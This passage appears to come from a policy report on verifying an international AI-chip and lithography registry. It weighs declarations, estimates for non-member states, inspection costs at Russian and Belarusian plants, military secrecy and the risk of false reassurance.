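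A state without a lithography programme should still sign a declaration of zero and accept an occasional visit. The declaration should name the country's chip plants and the laboratories that print on wafers, so that inspectors know where to look. The registry could first record "zero, weak confidence" and raise the confidence grade after comparing the declaration with suppliers' sales and visiting a site or two.

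For states outside the treaty, the registry would have to keep its own estimates, based on suppliers' records, open sources and whatever intelligence members share. Sales by ASML, Nikon and Canon would give a reasonable figure for imports, but the figure for domestically built machines could be little more than a guess. The registry should publish the domestic figure as a wide range rather than leave it blank, because readers may take a blank to mean zero.

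Taiwan is a special case because its plants make most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it is bound by the treaty's principles. The IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement that also involves the United States. A registry could use a similar arrangement without having to settle Taiwan's status.

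The draft's main reward for joining is that members could own AI chips and the means to make them without other states taking action against those members. This is a weak incentive for a country with a few 350 nm steppers, which cannot make useful AI chips. Russia might find lawful access to parts and servicing for its old ASML machines more persuasive. That access would also give the registry service records it could not otherwise get, but the governments that imposed the sanctions would have to agree to it.

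### Cost, secrecy and legitimacy

The first round of inspections would cost $875,000, less than a fifth of the price of one STP-350, assuming five inspectors spend five days at each of seven sites (ZNTC, Planar, Mapper, Mikron, NM-Tech, Integral and Kremniy EL). This estimate assumes $5,000 per inspector per day, including travel and laboratory work. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members of the Executive Council would pay the regular budget, so Russia and Belarus could not object to the cost unless they joined the council.

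Costs would rise sharply if governments wanted near-certainty. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which for 13 years allowed inspectors at former missile plants to weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them. Similar inspections at Planar would be disproportionate for a handful of steppers a year.

Military secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Mapper's sensors are meant partly for drones, and Ukraine has already struck Kremniy EL, so Russia could reasonably fear that a register of addresses would be used as a list of targets. The registry could keep locations confidential, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they exchanged coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement under the 1991 START treaty. But Russia would still have to trust every government with access, and it might refuse while the war continues.

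For sensitive data centres, Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. In a chip plant, the staff could cover other equipment while inspectors checked the tags and printed test wafers with their own mask. This would protect the plant's products but make an undeclared machine in the next room easier to hide. Inspectors would therefore need the floor plan and the right to enter a few rooms of their choice.

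Some governments may object that registration would lend legitimacy to a programme they have sanctioned. An official measurement of the STP-350's overlay could also help ZNTC sell it abroad. The treaty could state that registration does not affect sanctions, and the registry could keep its measurements confidential. ZNTC would still benefit somewhat, but probably less than other states would benefit from knowing what it can build.

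False reassurance is harder to prevent. Once a registry reports three steppers, people will tend to forget that the number came with a range and a weak grade. The registry should therefore always publish a total with its range and list the sites it has not visited.

A well-kept list of old machines could also draw attention away from hidden AI chips, where Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspections to fail first. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are likely to cause much of the trouble in Russia and Belarus. If inspectors are scarce, they should look for hidden AI chips first and visit ZNTC when they can.
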